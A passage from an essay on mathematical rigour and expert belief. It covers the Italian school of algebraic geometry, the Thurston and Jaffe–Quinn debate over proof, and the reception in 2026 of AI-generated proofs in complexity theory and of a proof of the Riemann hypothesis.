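Their most serious example was the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which studied surfaces defined by polynomial equations. From the 1890s Guido Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques worked out a classification of these surfaces. *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2022) quotes Castelnuovo's description of their method. They built a large number of examples in their heads and sorted them into two imaginary display cases, one for surfaces that behaved like curves and one for those that did not. The examples suggested properties that all surfaces might share. They tested each property on new examples and looked for a proof only if it passed.

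Enriques did not always feel the need for a proof. He and his student Fabio Conforto once tried and failed to prove a statement, and Conforto told him on a walk that he couldn't see why it was true. Enriques pointed his stick at a little dog on a window sill and said that, to him, it was as if Conforto were saying he couldn't see the dog.

Enriques was usually right. Kunihiko Kodaira and others later proved the classification by modern methods. David Mumford (1994), in the email *Re: Errors in Mathematics*, wrote that as far as he knew Enriques never published anything false, and that he openly admitted when a proof did not cover every case. Francesco Severi, who led the school from about 1930, also began with brilliant and correct discoveries, but Mumford describes his later books as "full of garbage". In 1946, for example, Severi claimed to prove that a surface of degree 6 has at most 52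 nodes, which are points where it looks like the tip of a double cone. Wolf Barth later constructed such a surface with 65.

Mathematicians elsewhere no longer knew which of the school's results had been proved. Oscar Zariski and André Weil had to rebuild the subject on new algebraic foundations in the 1940s and 1950s. Jeremy Gray, a historian of mathematics who also replied to Jaffe and Quinn, cautioned that the school's lack of rigour is clear mainly in hindsight, and that at the time its work looked like a rich mixture of results and open problems, as many subjects do today.

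De Toffoli and Fontanari think the school failed because its members could not share their methods. Enriques may have seen that his statements were true, but Conforto had no way to check. This seems right, and it also explains why Severi could do so much damage. If a school accepts results because its leader sees that they are true, its members have no independent way to tell when he stops being reliable. Severi's early successes made the problem worse by giving people good reason to trust him.

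### Thurston's reply

Thurston thought Jaffe and Quinn should have started by asking how mathematicians help people understand mathematics, rather than how mathematicians produce reliable theorems. He compared people who hold the usual view to a beginner who prints the first 10,000 primes and then realizes she didn't want the list.

Thurston argued that understanding takes many forms that a formal definition does not capture. A derivative can be the slope of a tangent, a speed, the best straight-line approximation to a curve, or what you see when you magnify the curve more and more. Mathematicians can turn all of these into the same definition, but a student who knows only the definition is missing most of what mathematicians know about derivatives.

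He also thought that mathematical knowledge exists mainly in the minds of the people working on a subject. As a graduate student he was surprised to find that some published theorems were generally known to be false, while others that everyone used had no written proof. When he doubted one of these, he could ask around until someone explained it. How long a proof takes to explain depends on the audience. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain parts of his Haken proof to topologists in two minutes but would have needed an hour for analysts, and for other parts it was the other way round.

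Thurston's main evidence was his own career. He began with foliations, which divide a space into layers, like the pages of a book. He quickly proved several major theorems and published the most important ones in the usual style. Within a couple of years people were leaving the subject, and mathematicians were advising students not to enter it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought interesting questions remained, but his papers were very hard for outsiders to follow, and people who wanted credit for theorems saw little left to prove. He had assumed that other mathematicians wanted answers, but they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves.

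Thurston handled three-manifolds differently. He sent lecture notes to about 1,200 people, gave many talks, and concentrated on explaining the background and his way of thinking. He was slow to publish proofs of theorems he knew how to prove, which left room for others to find their own proofs and get credit for them. The subject flourished. He insisted that he had not been speculating about Haken manifolds, because he had worked out the proof in detail and checked it carefully. The hard part was putting it in a form that others could follow.

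If this account is accurate, it's nearly the reverse of what Jaffe and Quinn would have predicted. Complete proofs led mathematicians to leave one subject, while a theorem with an incomplete published proof helped attract them to another. Both cases still fit Jaffe and Quinn's point about incentives, because people went where they could still earn credit. Thurston thought the remedy was to give credit for much more than theorems, including good explanations, while Jaffe and Quinn wanted to make sure that whoever proved a theorem got the credit for it.

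Two stories from one unusually gifted man are not much evidence about mathematics in general. Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor make a similar complaint in *As Thurston Says*, which traces how often writers on education and philosophy quote Thurston's essay to support general claims, although mathematicians' opinions about the purpose of proof vary widely. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) adds that readers often forget he was defending his own work. Armand Borel, who also replied to Jaffe and Quinn, thought the lack of solid proofs had probably harmed Thurston's programme.

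In the essay he submitted in October 1993, Thurston argued for clearer and simpler proofs rather than lower standards, so that mistakes would be easier to spot. But he also said that written documents were "not really primary", and gave Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example, because experts had accepted its main ideas long before they could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn answered in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that by December the details were still inconclusive, so the written documents "really are primary". The experts turned out to be right about the theorem, but they hadn't noticed the gap in the proof from its main ideas, and someone had to read the manuscript line by line to find it.

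### Would labels help?

The *Bulletin* published replies from 15 other mathematicians and physicists. Michael Atiyah agreed that people should distinguish proved results from heuristic ones, but found Jaffe and Quinn too authoritarian. He argued that new subjects need a period of adventurous guesswork, and that mathematics would be poorer if someone had made Euler wait for rigour. He also disagreed with them about credit, arguing that W. V. D. Hodge rightly still gets most of it for his main theorem, although better analysts had to correct his faulty proof. Albert Schwarz, a mathematical physicist, pointed out that a rigorous proof is sometimes a hundred times harder to find than the heuristic argument and sometimes a good exercise for a student, so no general rule about credit can cover both cases.

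Saunders Mac Lane thought that Jaffe and Quinn were too lenient. In his reply, he wrote that a result "is not mathematics until it is finally proved". He recalled a conversation in Riyadh in 1982, when he and Atiyah compared how they worked. Mac Lane started with definitions and calculated until he saw what might be true, while Atiyah started with a vague idea and reached the definitions last. They agreed that they were both aiming for theorems with proofs.

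Gray made the best objection to labels. As far as he knew, all of Jaffe and Quinn's cautionary tales were about people who had done their best to publish correct statements. An author who believes she has a proof will not call her result a conjecture, and a referee who shares her intuitions may not ask her to. Thurston would not have labelled his theorem speculative, and he'd have been right not to. Labels would work better for results whose authors know they lack a proof, such as the probable counterexamples for which Igor Pak suggested separate journals.

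René Thom, whose later work was another of the cautionary tales, cheerfully admitted that he had let his standards slip after winning the Fields Medal in 1958. He liked the idea of labelling papers and proposed a baby's cradle for those that others could still correct and improve, and a tombstone for those that claimed full rigor. Benoit Mandelbrot, best known for his work on fractals, was angrier and accused Jaffe and Quinn of wanting a "police state". He thought that people like Poincaré would leave mathematics if they had to publish only complete proofs.

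Jaffe and Quinn replied that few of their critics had suffered from the problem. A leading mathematician can judge a doubtful paper or ask its author, but most people have only the published literature. Thurston's story supports them on this. As a student he could rely on unwritten knowledge because he was at Berkeley, surrounded by people who had it, but someone working alone, or fifty years later, doesn't have those people to ask.

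### Methods and second proofs

Jaffe and Quinn also valued proofs as a source of techniques for other problems. The philosopher Yehuda Rav, who imagined an oracle that could settle any mathematical question, centred his 1999 account of proof on this idea. He held that a theorem is little more than a headline for its proof, which contains most of the knowledge. One of his examples was Goldbach's conjecture. Very little depends on whether it is true, but attempts to prove it helped produce sieve methods, which number theorists now use on many other problems.

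The example shows that people can learn a great deal by looking for a proof, even if they never find one. But it doesn't show that the truth of theorems matters as little as Rav suggests. Goldbach's conjecture has unusually few consequences, whereas number theorists have proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and for those it matters very much whether the hypothesis is true.

Schwarz gave a better example of a proof that was worth more than its theorem. If you start with 1 and √2 and repeatedly replace the two numbers with their average and the square root of their product, after three rounds they agree to nine decimal places, at 1.198140235. Gauss noticed that this seemed to be the ratio of a circle's circumference to the length of a lemniscate (a figure-eight curve) of the same width. By 1799 he had checked the match to eleven places, and he could have gone on until nobody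 would seriously doubt it. But in proving it he discovered properties of elliptic functions that are far more interesting than the coincidence. Schwarz expected the same to happen with some of the string theorists' conjectures, which had passed so many numerical checks that they were almost impossible to doubt.

Mathematicians also re-prove theorems that nobody doubts, as they have with Euclid's theorem on the primes. The Italian school tried to do this with a central theorem about surfaces, which gives the number of independent ways to vary a curve on a surface beyond the most obvious ones. Enriques published a geometric proof in 1904, which other mathematicians accepted at first but then found a gap in. Poincaré proved the theorem in 1910 by methods from analysis. Mumford (2011), in *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest*, explains that this made the theory sound, but that the Italians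 found the analytic approach alien and kept looking for a geometric proof. Enriques was still working on one in the 1930s. He called his 1936 version fully rigorous, but Castelnuovo, who edited his last book, said that it had many gaps.

Mumford judges Enriques more kindly. Enriques was reasoning about curves infinitely close to a given curve without being able to define them precisely, much as Leibniz had done with infinitesimals in calculus. His ideas were correct and anticipated those Alexander Grothendieck later used to prove the theorem algebraically. So three decades of work on a theorem already known to be true led Enriques to an important new idea, although others had to make it precise.

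People also re-prove theorems to guard against mistakes. Hirsch suggested, at least half in jest, that confidence in a theorem should fall if thirty years pass without a new independent proof. The new proof needs to take a different route, because reusing an argument can preserve its mistakes. Gauss's first proof that every polynomial equation has a solution in the complex numbers relied on an unproved claim about curves. When he returned to the argument fifty years later, he left the same gap, which nobody filled until 1920.

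Mathematicians may value these extra proofs for their own sake or for what they learn from them, and the habit of re-proving theorems is consistent with both. A better test is a proof that people prize even though it taught them less than they had hoped. The prime number theorem, which describes how common the primes are, was proved in 1896 using complex analysis. G. H. Hardy said in 1921 that an elementary proof, without complex analysis, would force mathematicians to rethink the whole theory. Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found one in 1948. Mathematicians greatly admired the achievement, although it did not transform the subject and the older approach is still the usual one.

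Mathematicians do seem to value some proofs partly for their own sake. In most of the other cases, though, they wanted to learn something, as with Thurston's three-manifolds, Gauss's curve and the complaints about the four colour theorem. The two motives are hard to separate in practice, because nobody can tell in advance what they will learn from a proof. Enriques wanted a geometric proof because he thought the theorem deserved one, and he could not have known that it would lead him towards ideas that Grothendieck would need.

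### "The death of proof"

In the same year as Jaffe and Quinn's article, the science writer John Horgan published a cover story in Scientific American called "The Death of Proof". He argued that computer experiments, machine-generated proofs, probabilistic proofs and computer graphics were replacing traditional proof, and suggested that Wiles's proof might be a "splendid anachronism". Mathematicians sent the magazine many angry letters. Two mathematicians, David Hoffman and Hermann Karcher, named a surface after Horgan. Numerical calculations strongly suggested that the Horgan surface existed, but one can prove that it doesn't.

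In Scientific American's *How William Thurston (RIP) Helped Bring About "The Death of Proof"*, Horgan later wrote that he had no regrets and that the trends he described had continued partly because of Thurston's leadership. This misrepresents Thurston, who encouraged mathematicians to use computers and pictures but wanted them to explain their proofs better, not to do without them.

In 2019 Horgan asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about the state of proof. Aaronson replied in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated* that the evidence of the past 26 years went against Horgan's thesis. Mathematicians had proved the Poincaré conjecture and many other famous statements by traditional means, and probabilistic proofs had found uses in cryptography but hardly any in mathematical research. He gave two reasons why less rigorous methods had not taken over. First, people who use such a method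 may know when to trust it, but others usually can't tell. Second, anyone who cares about rigour needs the results she builds on to be rigorous too, so the more people collaborate, the more they need proofs. The Italian school illustrates both reasons.

Part of Aaronson's answer is now out of date. He mentioned a proposal that mathematicians discuss only the ideas and leave the tedious checking to computers. He thought it had not caught on because writing a computer-checkable proof took a huge amount of time and gave almost no new insight. Thurston had likewise called formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being, though he predicted that interactive proof programs would become part of mathematicians' normal equipment. AI systems can now write such proofs in days, as they did for Fermat's Last Theorem.

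This makes the proposal practical, and it could satisfy both sides of the 1993 quarrel. Jaffe and Quinn would get a literature that strangers can rely on, and Thurston's admirers could spend their time explaining ideas instead of writing out details. But the proposal only works if somebody understands the ideas, and in 2026 mathematicians have had to decide how to judge proofs that nobody yet understands.

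## Matrix multiplication and other expert beliefs tested by the proofs of 2026

Many of these proofs came from complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs. Researchers had tried for decades to prove its main conjectures without success, so they had formed opinions about them from other evidence. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled enough of these conjectures that the opinions could be compared with the answers.

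### P versus NP

A puzzle has a row of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and a setting of the whole row satisfies the rule if at least one of the three is in its named position. The problem is to decide whether any setting satisfies every rule. Checking a proposed setting is quick, but ten switches have about 1,000 settings, and a few hundred have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can solve quickly, where "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The switch puzzle is NP-complete, so a quick way to solve it would give a quick way to solve everything in NP, and P would equal NP. By late November 2026, nobody had proved or disproved that P equals NP.

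Most experts think that P and NP differ. William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, polled his colleagues in 2002, 2012 and 2019, and the share who thought so rose from 61% to 83% and then to 88%. Among those he counted as experts on the question, it was 99% in 2019. Part of the early rise probably came from people making up their minds, since 22 of the 100 respondents in 2002 were unsure. The polls measure agreement rather than evidence, and the respondents' opinions were not independent, because they had read the same papers and talked to one another.

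The best-known evidence is that people have looked for a quick method for 50 years and failed. Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, holds, like Paseau, that proof is only a strong form of evidence, and he argues for this using complexity theory. He says that if people want proofs for the certainty, any other way of gathering as much evidence is just as good. Complexity theorists already work this way, because they can rarely prove their main conjectures and so prove simpler statements that bear on them.

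But Shimi warns against giving the 50 years of failure much weight. A failed search is evidence that there is nothing to find only if the searchers were skilled, and computer science is a young subject whose researchers may not be very good at finding fast algorithms.

Scott Aaronson's case for P ≠ NP depends more on the match between known algorithms and hardness proofs than on the failure to find fast algorithms for NP-hard problems. In one such problem, each rule lists positions for three switches and is satisfied if at least one switch is in its listed position. If you set every switch by tossing a coin, each rule has a 1/8 chance of failing, so on average you satisfy 7/8 of the rules. A computer can quickly find a setting that does at least this well. In the 1990s Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even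 when some setting satisfies all the rules. If P = NP, both tasks are easy, and it would be very odd for the known algorithms to stop exactly where the hardness proofs begin.

Researchers have found many such boundaries in unrelated problems, and Aaronson compares them to an invisible electric fence. The argument resembles Timothy Gowers's principle that surprising mathematical statements are never true by accident. It also largely avoids Shimi's objection, because it relies on where algorithms succeed as well as where they fail.

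### From 3 to 2.37

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Each entry in the product of two n × n matrices combines a row of one with a column of the other, which takes n multiplications. There are n² entries, so the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), times one with rows (e, f) and (g, h), the entries of the product are

ae + bg, af + bh, ce + dg, cf + dh

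This appears to need eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The products a(f − h) and (a + b)h add up to af + bh, because the two terms in ah cancel. Similarly, (c + d)e and d(g − e) add up to ce + dg. Using four products for two entries saves nothing so far. But Strassen reused these four, so he needed only three more for the other two entries: (a + d)(e + h), (c − a)(e + f) and (b − d)(g + h).

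The letters can also stand for matrices, so the trick works on blocks, on blocks within those blocks, and so on. Doubling the size then requires 7 times as many multiplications instead of 8. For matrices with 1,024 rows, the count falls from about 1.07 billion to 282 million. In general, the count for matrices with n rows is n raised to the power log₂ 7, which is about 2.81. The extra additions don't change the exponent.

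The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n, up to arbitrarily small margins, that bounds the number of steps an algorithm needs to multiply two n × n matrices. It can't be below 2, because the algorithm has to produce n² entries. By the late 1980s Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had brought the upper bound down to 2.376. Over the next 35 years, increasingly elaborate versions of the same approach lowered it by less than 0.005.

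Many researchers still expected the true exponent to be 2. Nobody had found a reason that matrix multiplication should need more than a constant multiple of n² operations, and constant factors don't affect the exponent. Other basic tasks, such as multiplying polynomials, had turned out to take only slightly more operations than writing down the answer. In 2005 Henry Cohn and colleagues proposed conjectures about finite groups that would imply an exponent of 2, though a later team that included Cohn ruled out one large class of groups for this purpose.

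In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a November 2026 blog post, Aaronson (2026) recalls that colleagues often expressed "extreme confidence" that ω = 2. He was sceptical because he saw no strong argument for either 2 or a larger value.

### Exactly 9/4

OpenAI announced an upper bound of 2.258 on the exponent of matrix multiplication in September 2026 and 9/4, or 2.25, in October. The new method starts from the fact that multiplying polynomials takes few multiplications of their coefficients. The product (p + qx)(r + sx) has coefficients pr, ps + qr and qs, which take four multiplications to compute directly. But ps + qr equals (p + q)(r + s) − pr − qs, so three are enough. In general, multiplying a polynomial with k coefficients by one with m takes k + m − 1 multiplications instead of km.

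Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, explain how to get matrix products out of polynomial products. They start with a large batch of products that share a factor f, and make two kinds of exchange:

- Two products of f with polynomials of m coefficients can become one with a polynomial of m + 1 coefficients and one with a polynomial of m − 1.
- One product of f with a long polynomial can become three smaller products. If f has two coefficients and the other polynomial has four, their product has five. The bottom two can hold f times one number, the top two can hold f times another, and a limiting argument makes room for a third product in the middle.

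These small products, a number times a list or a row times a column, are the simplest cases of matrix multiplication. With both exchanges, three products of two-coefficient polynomials yield five small matrix products, on average over a large batch. Reassembling them into large square matrices gives an exponent of at most 3 log 3 / log(10/3), or about 2.74, which is lower than Strassen's. The best combination of exchanges, over polynomials of every length, lowers the bound to 9/4.

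Other researchers re-proved the bound within a month. OpenAI's argument covered only the complex numbers and did not construct an algorithm. Amanov and colleagues extended it to every field (a number system with the usual addition, subtraction, multiplication and division). Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructed explicit identities like Strassen's and applied them block by block, as Strassen did. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, also gave an algorithm. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) cites a version by Yuval Filmus with its own Lean formalization.

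Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of these exchanges can give an exponent below 9/4. Nobody knew then whether 9/4 was the true exponent or just the limit of this method. The previous approach had stalled near 2.37, well above the true value.

On 24 November OpenAI published a 111-page proof that no algorithm for matrix multiplication can have an exponent below 9/4. Maier (2026) outlines the argument, a proof by contradiction, in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If an algorithm beat 9/4 by some fixed margin, one could use it repeatedly to compress certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. But a companion result limits how far such networks can be compressed, and enough rounds would exceed that limit.

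The fraction 9/4 comes from geometry. The proof assigns shared information a value that behaves like a distance. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) calculates the fraction from the critical shape, a tripod with three arms of length 1. Any two tips are 2 apart, so the three distances add up to 6. Information shared by all three tips has a value of 8/3, and 6 divided by 8/3 is 9/4.

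The paper also gives a bound for each size of matrix. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 1,000 this is about 2.8 million. One of the best earlier bounds, by Markus Bläser, was 2.5n², and the new one is higher only when n is above 625.

The human re-proofs cover only the upper bound, so confidence in the lower bound depends mainly on Lean. The formal theorem is that ω = 9/4 over every field. Maier read the statement and found it short and clear. It defines an algorithm as a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, each counted as one step, that must produce every entry of the product exactly. The theorem doesn't cover algorithms that use division, which the paper allows, or the bound for each n. Strassen showed in 1973 that leaving out division doesn't change the exponent, at least over infinite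 fields.

In its October announcement *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company withdrew three papers in algebraic geometry that month because of a sign error. None of the three had a formal proof, which is a good reason to trust the formalized results more than the others.

Aaronson was more surprised by the lower bound than by the value. He had never expected any bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

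### Multiplying whole numbers

The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. Around 1960 Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the leading mathematicians of the century, conjectured that no method could do much better. Within a week Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, refuted this with the same trick that multiplies two-coefficient polynomials using three multiplications instead of four. In 1971 Strassen and Arnold Schönhage conjectured that the limit was n log n, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found an algorithm that reached it.

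OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 is faster still. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives its running time as n(log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". For numbers with a billion billion digits, the smaller exponent saves about four steps in every ten trillion. As with the Mertens conjecture, computing examples could never have disproved the belief.

### The unique games conjecture

A unique game consists of variables and rules. Each rule links two variables so that the value of either determines the value of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by trying each value for one variable and following the rules from there. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes hard if even a few rules have to fail. For example, his conjecture implies that, with enough possible values for each variable, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which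 99% of the rules can hold from games in which at most 1% can.

There was evidence for and against the unique games conjecture. In 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an algorithm for unique games that was much faster than any known for typical NP-complete problems, which suggested that the conjecture might be false. In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed the proof of a weaker version of it. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when rumours of an AI proof spread in September 2026.

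OpenAI released its proof in October, with a Lean certificate. Aaronson says his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had never doubted the conjecture, though many of her colleagues had. She had worked towards a proof for years, and found OpenAI's paper almost impossible to read without AI help.

The result also strengthens Aaronson's argument from the fence. The Max Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a quick method that always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. Khot's conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard, and according to Moshkovitz, OpenAI's paper also proves this directly. If P = NP, it would be one more coincidence that NP-hardness begins where the quick method's guarantee ends.

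### The exponential time hypothesis, and VP versus VNP

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the time needed to solve the switch puzzle grows exponentially with the number of switches. This exponential time hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP, and researchers used it for decades to derive limits on other algorithms. On 26 October OpenAI announced that the hypothesis is false. The time its algorithm takes grows less than exponentially, but the algorithm is still far too slow to show that P = NP.

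Ryan Williams of MIT led an outside group that examined the proof, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi to help. 许 (2026) says in the Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before publication. Lean has checked a slightly weaker result that still refutes the hypothesis.

Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm just tries every setting for any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, a number with 39,457 digits. Experience with real puzzles therefore could not show whether a cleverer algorithm existed. This is an extreme case of Shimi's warning, because people had been searching in the wrong place as well as with limited skill.

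Leslie Valiant posed VP versus VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, in the late 1970s. The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix is ad − bc, and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both are sums of a huge number of products and differ only in the signs. The signs allow so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant quickly, while the best known methods for the permanent of an n × n matrix take about 2ⁿ steps. Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n.

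Anthropic published a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI published another later that day. Both come with formal proofs in Lean. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the lower bounds are well below exponential, but they are enough to prove the conjecture.

Aaronson also reports lowering his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the exponential time hypothesis was disproved, then raising it to 96% after the proofs that VP and VNP differ. The drop to 95% looks too small for anyone who had firmly believed the hypothesis, which must be false if P = NP. Someone who was 97% sure that P ≠ NP, and thought the hypothesis 90% likely to be true if so, should fall to about 76% on learning that it is false. Aaronson may have had less faith in the hypothesis than that. He also learned how it fails, and an algorithm that barely beats exponential growth is a much smaller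 step towards P = NP than the failure alone might suggest.

The rise to 96% makes sense if he already expected the result. On standard assumptions, a slightly stronger form of P ≠ NP implies that VP and VNP differ. By the rule for verified consequences applied to Euler's sum, a rise from 95% to 96% means he was already about 99% sure that they differ.

### Beliefs and outcomes

Aaronson's posts record what experts had expected about three other results:

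- **L and BPL.** OpenAI proved that a computer with very little memory can solve the same yes-or-no problems with or without random coin tosses.
- **Unitary synthesis.** In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently perform any operation on its quantum bits if it could look up ordinary data in a suitable table. OpenAI proved that it could, although the proof gives no efficient way to make the table.
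- **The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.** This statement about polynomials, from 2009, implies that quantum computers have no enormous advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data, when one counts how much of the data they have to look up. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says that most experts doubted such an advantage existed anyway.

| Question | What experts expected | How firmly | Answer |
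|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication exponent | 2 | Many expected it, some with "extreme confidence" | 9/4 |
| Steps to multiply n-digit numbers | n log n at best | Standard conjecture since 1971 | Fewer than n log n |
| Exponential time hypothesis | True | Researchers relied on it for decades | False |
| Unitary synthesis | Impossible | Most expected this | Possible |
| Unique games conjecture | No consensus | Many doubted it | True |
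| Are VP and VNP different? | Yes | Widely expected | Yes |
| Are L and BPL equal? | Yes | "Never in serious doubt" | Yes |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | True | Most doubted that the speedups it rules out exist | True |

Experts leaned clearly one way on seven of these questions and were wrong about four of them. Outside this set, the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be true, as most number theorists believed, and the bunkbed conjecture had already turned out to be false. So wide agreement among experts does not make a conjecture nearly certain.

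Three of the four mistakes concerned exact rates of growth: an exponent of exactly 2, a limit of exactly n log n, and a fully exponential running time. Experts did better on broader questions, such as whether two classes of problems differ at all, though unitary synthesis is an exception. This pattern would make sense if their evidence was good enough to show roughly how hard a problem is but not to give a precise value. P ≠ NP is a broad claim, so the failure of the exponential time hypothesis casts less doubt on it than it may seem to.

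The reasons behind a belief also seem to matter more than how strongly people held it. Aaronson doubted that ω = 2 because he couldn't find a good argument for it, much as Igor Pak doubted the bunkbed conjecture because it was such a strong claim with so little evidence. Neither had a counterargument. But both told these stories after they had turned out to be right, and most of the table's entries come from Aaronson's recollections of his colleagues' views. Gasarch's polls are better evidence in this respect, because he recorded the answers before anyone knew which were correct.

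The table can't show how often expert intuition is right in general, because its problems are not a random sample. They were all still open in 2026, so the methods experts knew had failed to solve them, and experts' intuitions come largely from experience with those methods. Many conjectures that experts judged correctly were missing because someone had proved them years earlier. Attention is selective too. OpenAI released 372 results on one day in October, and Aaronson listed only those he cared about most.

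Some mistakes are also easier to expose than others. A single algorithm refutes the claim that no fast algorithm exists, but confirming the claim requires an argument about every possible algorithm. Experts who believe many such claims will therefore tend to learn which are wrong before they learn which are right. Refuting the belief that ω = 2, by contrast, took a lower bound, so the belief might have survived for decades longer if AI systems had been good only at finding algorithms.

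The results are also not independent of one another. Zhou uses one geometric framework, which builds on OpenAI's work, to study matrix multiplication, to refute the exponential time hypothesis again and to separate VP from VNP. If one new set of ideas settled several of these questions, they are a weaker test of expert judgment than the same number of unrelated questions.

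## The Riemann hypothesis: strong evidence, then a proof nobody had read

The Riemann hypothesis is, roughly, the claim that the number of primes up to any point differs from the expected number by no more than chance would produce. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and most number theorists came to believe it long before anyone could prove it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. Within a day other people had very good reason to be sure the hypothesis is true, although nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof.

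### Zeros on a line

For any s greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ...

so Euler's sum of inverse squares is ζ(2). Euler found that ζ(s) also equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − 1/pˢ), for each prime p, and this ties the function to the primes. Riemann let s be a complex number a + bi and extended the function to values of s where the sum has no limit. The extended function is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians call these zeros trivial. It has infinitely many others, all with a between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that a is exactly 1/2 for every one of them, which puts them all on one vertical line. The lowest one above the real axis is close to 1/2 + 14.13i.

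Each of these zeros adds a wave to the count of primes, much as it does to the running total in the Mertens conjecture. The wave grows roughly as xᵃ. If a is always 1/2, the number of primes up to x differs from the logarithmic integral li(x) by at most about √x × ln x / 25. When x is a billion, this bound is about 26,000, and the true difference is 1,701. A single zero with a = 0.9 would eventually break this bound, because the errors would grow about 63-fold instead of tenfold each time x grew a hundredfold.

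Riemann stated the hypothesis for a rescaled version of the function, whose roots are all real if the zeros of ζ are on the line. He called it "very probable" that the roots are all real. He then wrote that he had put aside the search for a proof "after some fleeting vain attempts", because his immediate purpose did not require one (English translation quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

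### The evidence before 2026

A computer can prove that all the zeros up to a given height are on the line. Along the line, mathematicians can replace the zeta function with a real-valued function that is 0 at exactly the same points. Up to height 100 this function changes sign 29 times, so at least 29 zeros are on the line. A separate calculation counts every zero up to that height, on the line or off it, and also gives 29, so all of them are on the line. In 2021 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian used this method up to a height of 3 trillion, which covers more than 12 trillion zeros.

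The Mertens conjecture gave mathematicians reason to be wary of this list, since the zeta function also involves quantities that grow too slowly to show up in computations. They had tried to cover the infinitely many remaining zeros by proving that a certain share of them is on the line. In August 2026 Claude raised that share from about 42% to about 67%, which according to Anthropic was a by-product of a request to prove the hypothesis itself. Scientific American pointed out that even 100% would not have been enough, because infinitely many exceptions can still make up 0% of the total, just as square numbers make up 0% of the whole numbers. The number theorist James Maynard told the magazine that he saw "no pathway" from any of these approaches to the actual hypothesis. He may well have been right, since the proof three months later used a different approach.

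Mathematicians had also proved a close relative of the hypothesis. It concerns equations such as y² = x³ + x + 1, with the arithmetic done on remainders after division by a prime p. When p = 5, this equation has 8 solutions, 3 more than p. Helmut Hasse proved in the 1930s that the number of solutions to an equation of this type differs from p by at most 2√p, or about 2,000 for a prime near a million. Each such equation has its own zeta function, and Hasse's bound is equivalent to all of that function's zeros having real part 1/2. André Weil extended the theorem to all curves in the 1940s, and Pierre Deligne extended it to higher dimensions in 1974. By Pólya's standards this was excellent evidence for the original hypothesis. The analogy was incomplete, though, because the proofs used geometry that nobody knew how to imitate for the ordinary whole numbers.

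Random models also supported the hypothesis. In the model that supports Goldbach's conjecture, the number of primes up to n typically differs from its expected value by about √n, which is, up to small factors, the error the hypothesis allows. This was a good reason to expect the hypothesis to be true, but it explained little, because the hypothesis is more or less the claim that the primes are as irregular as the model assumes and no more.

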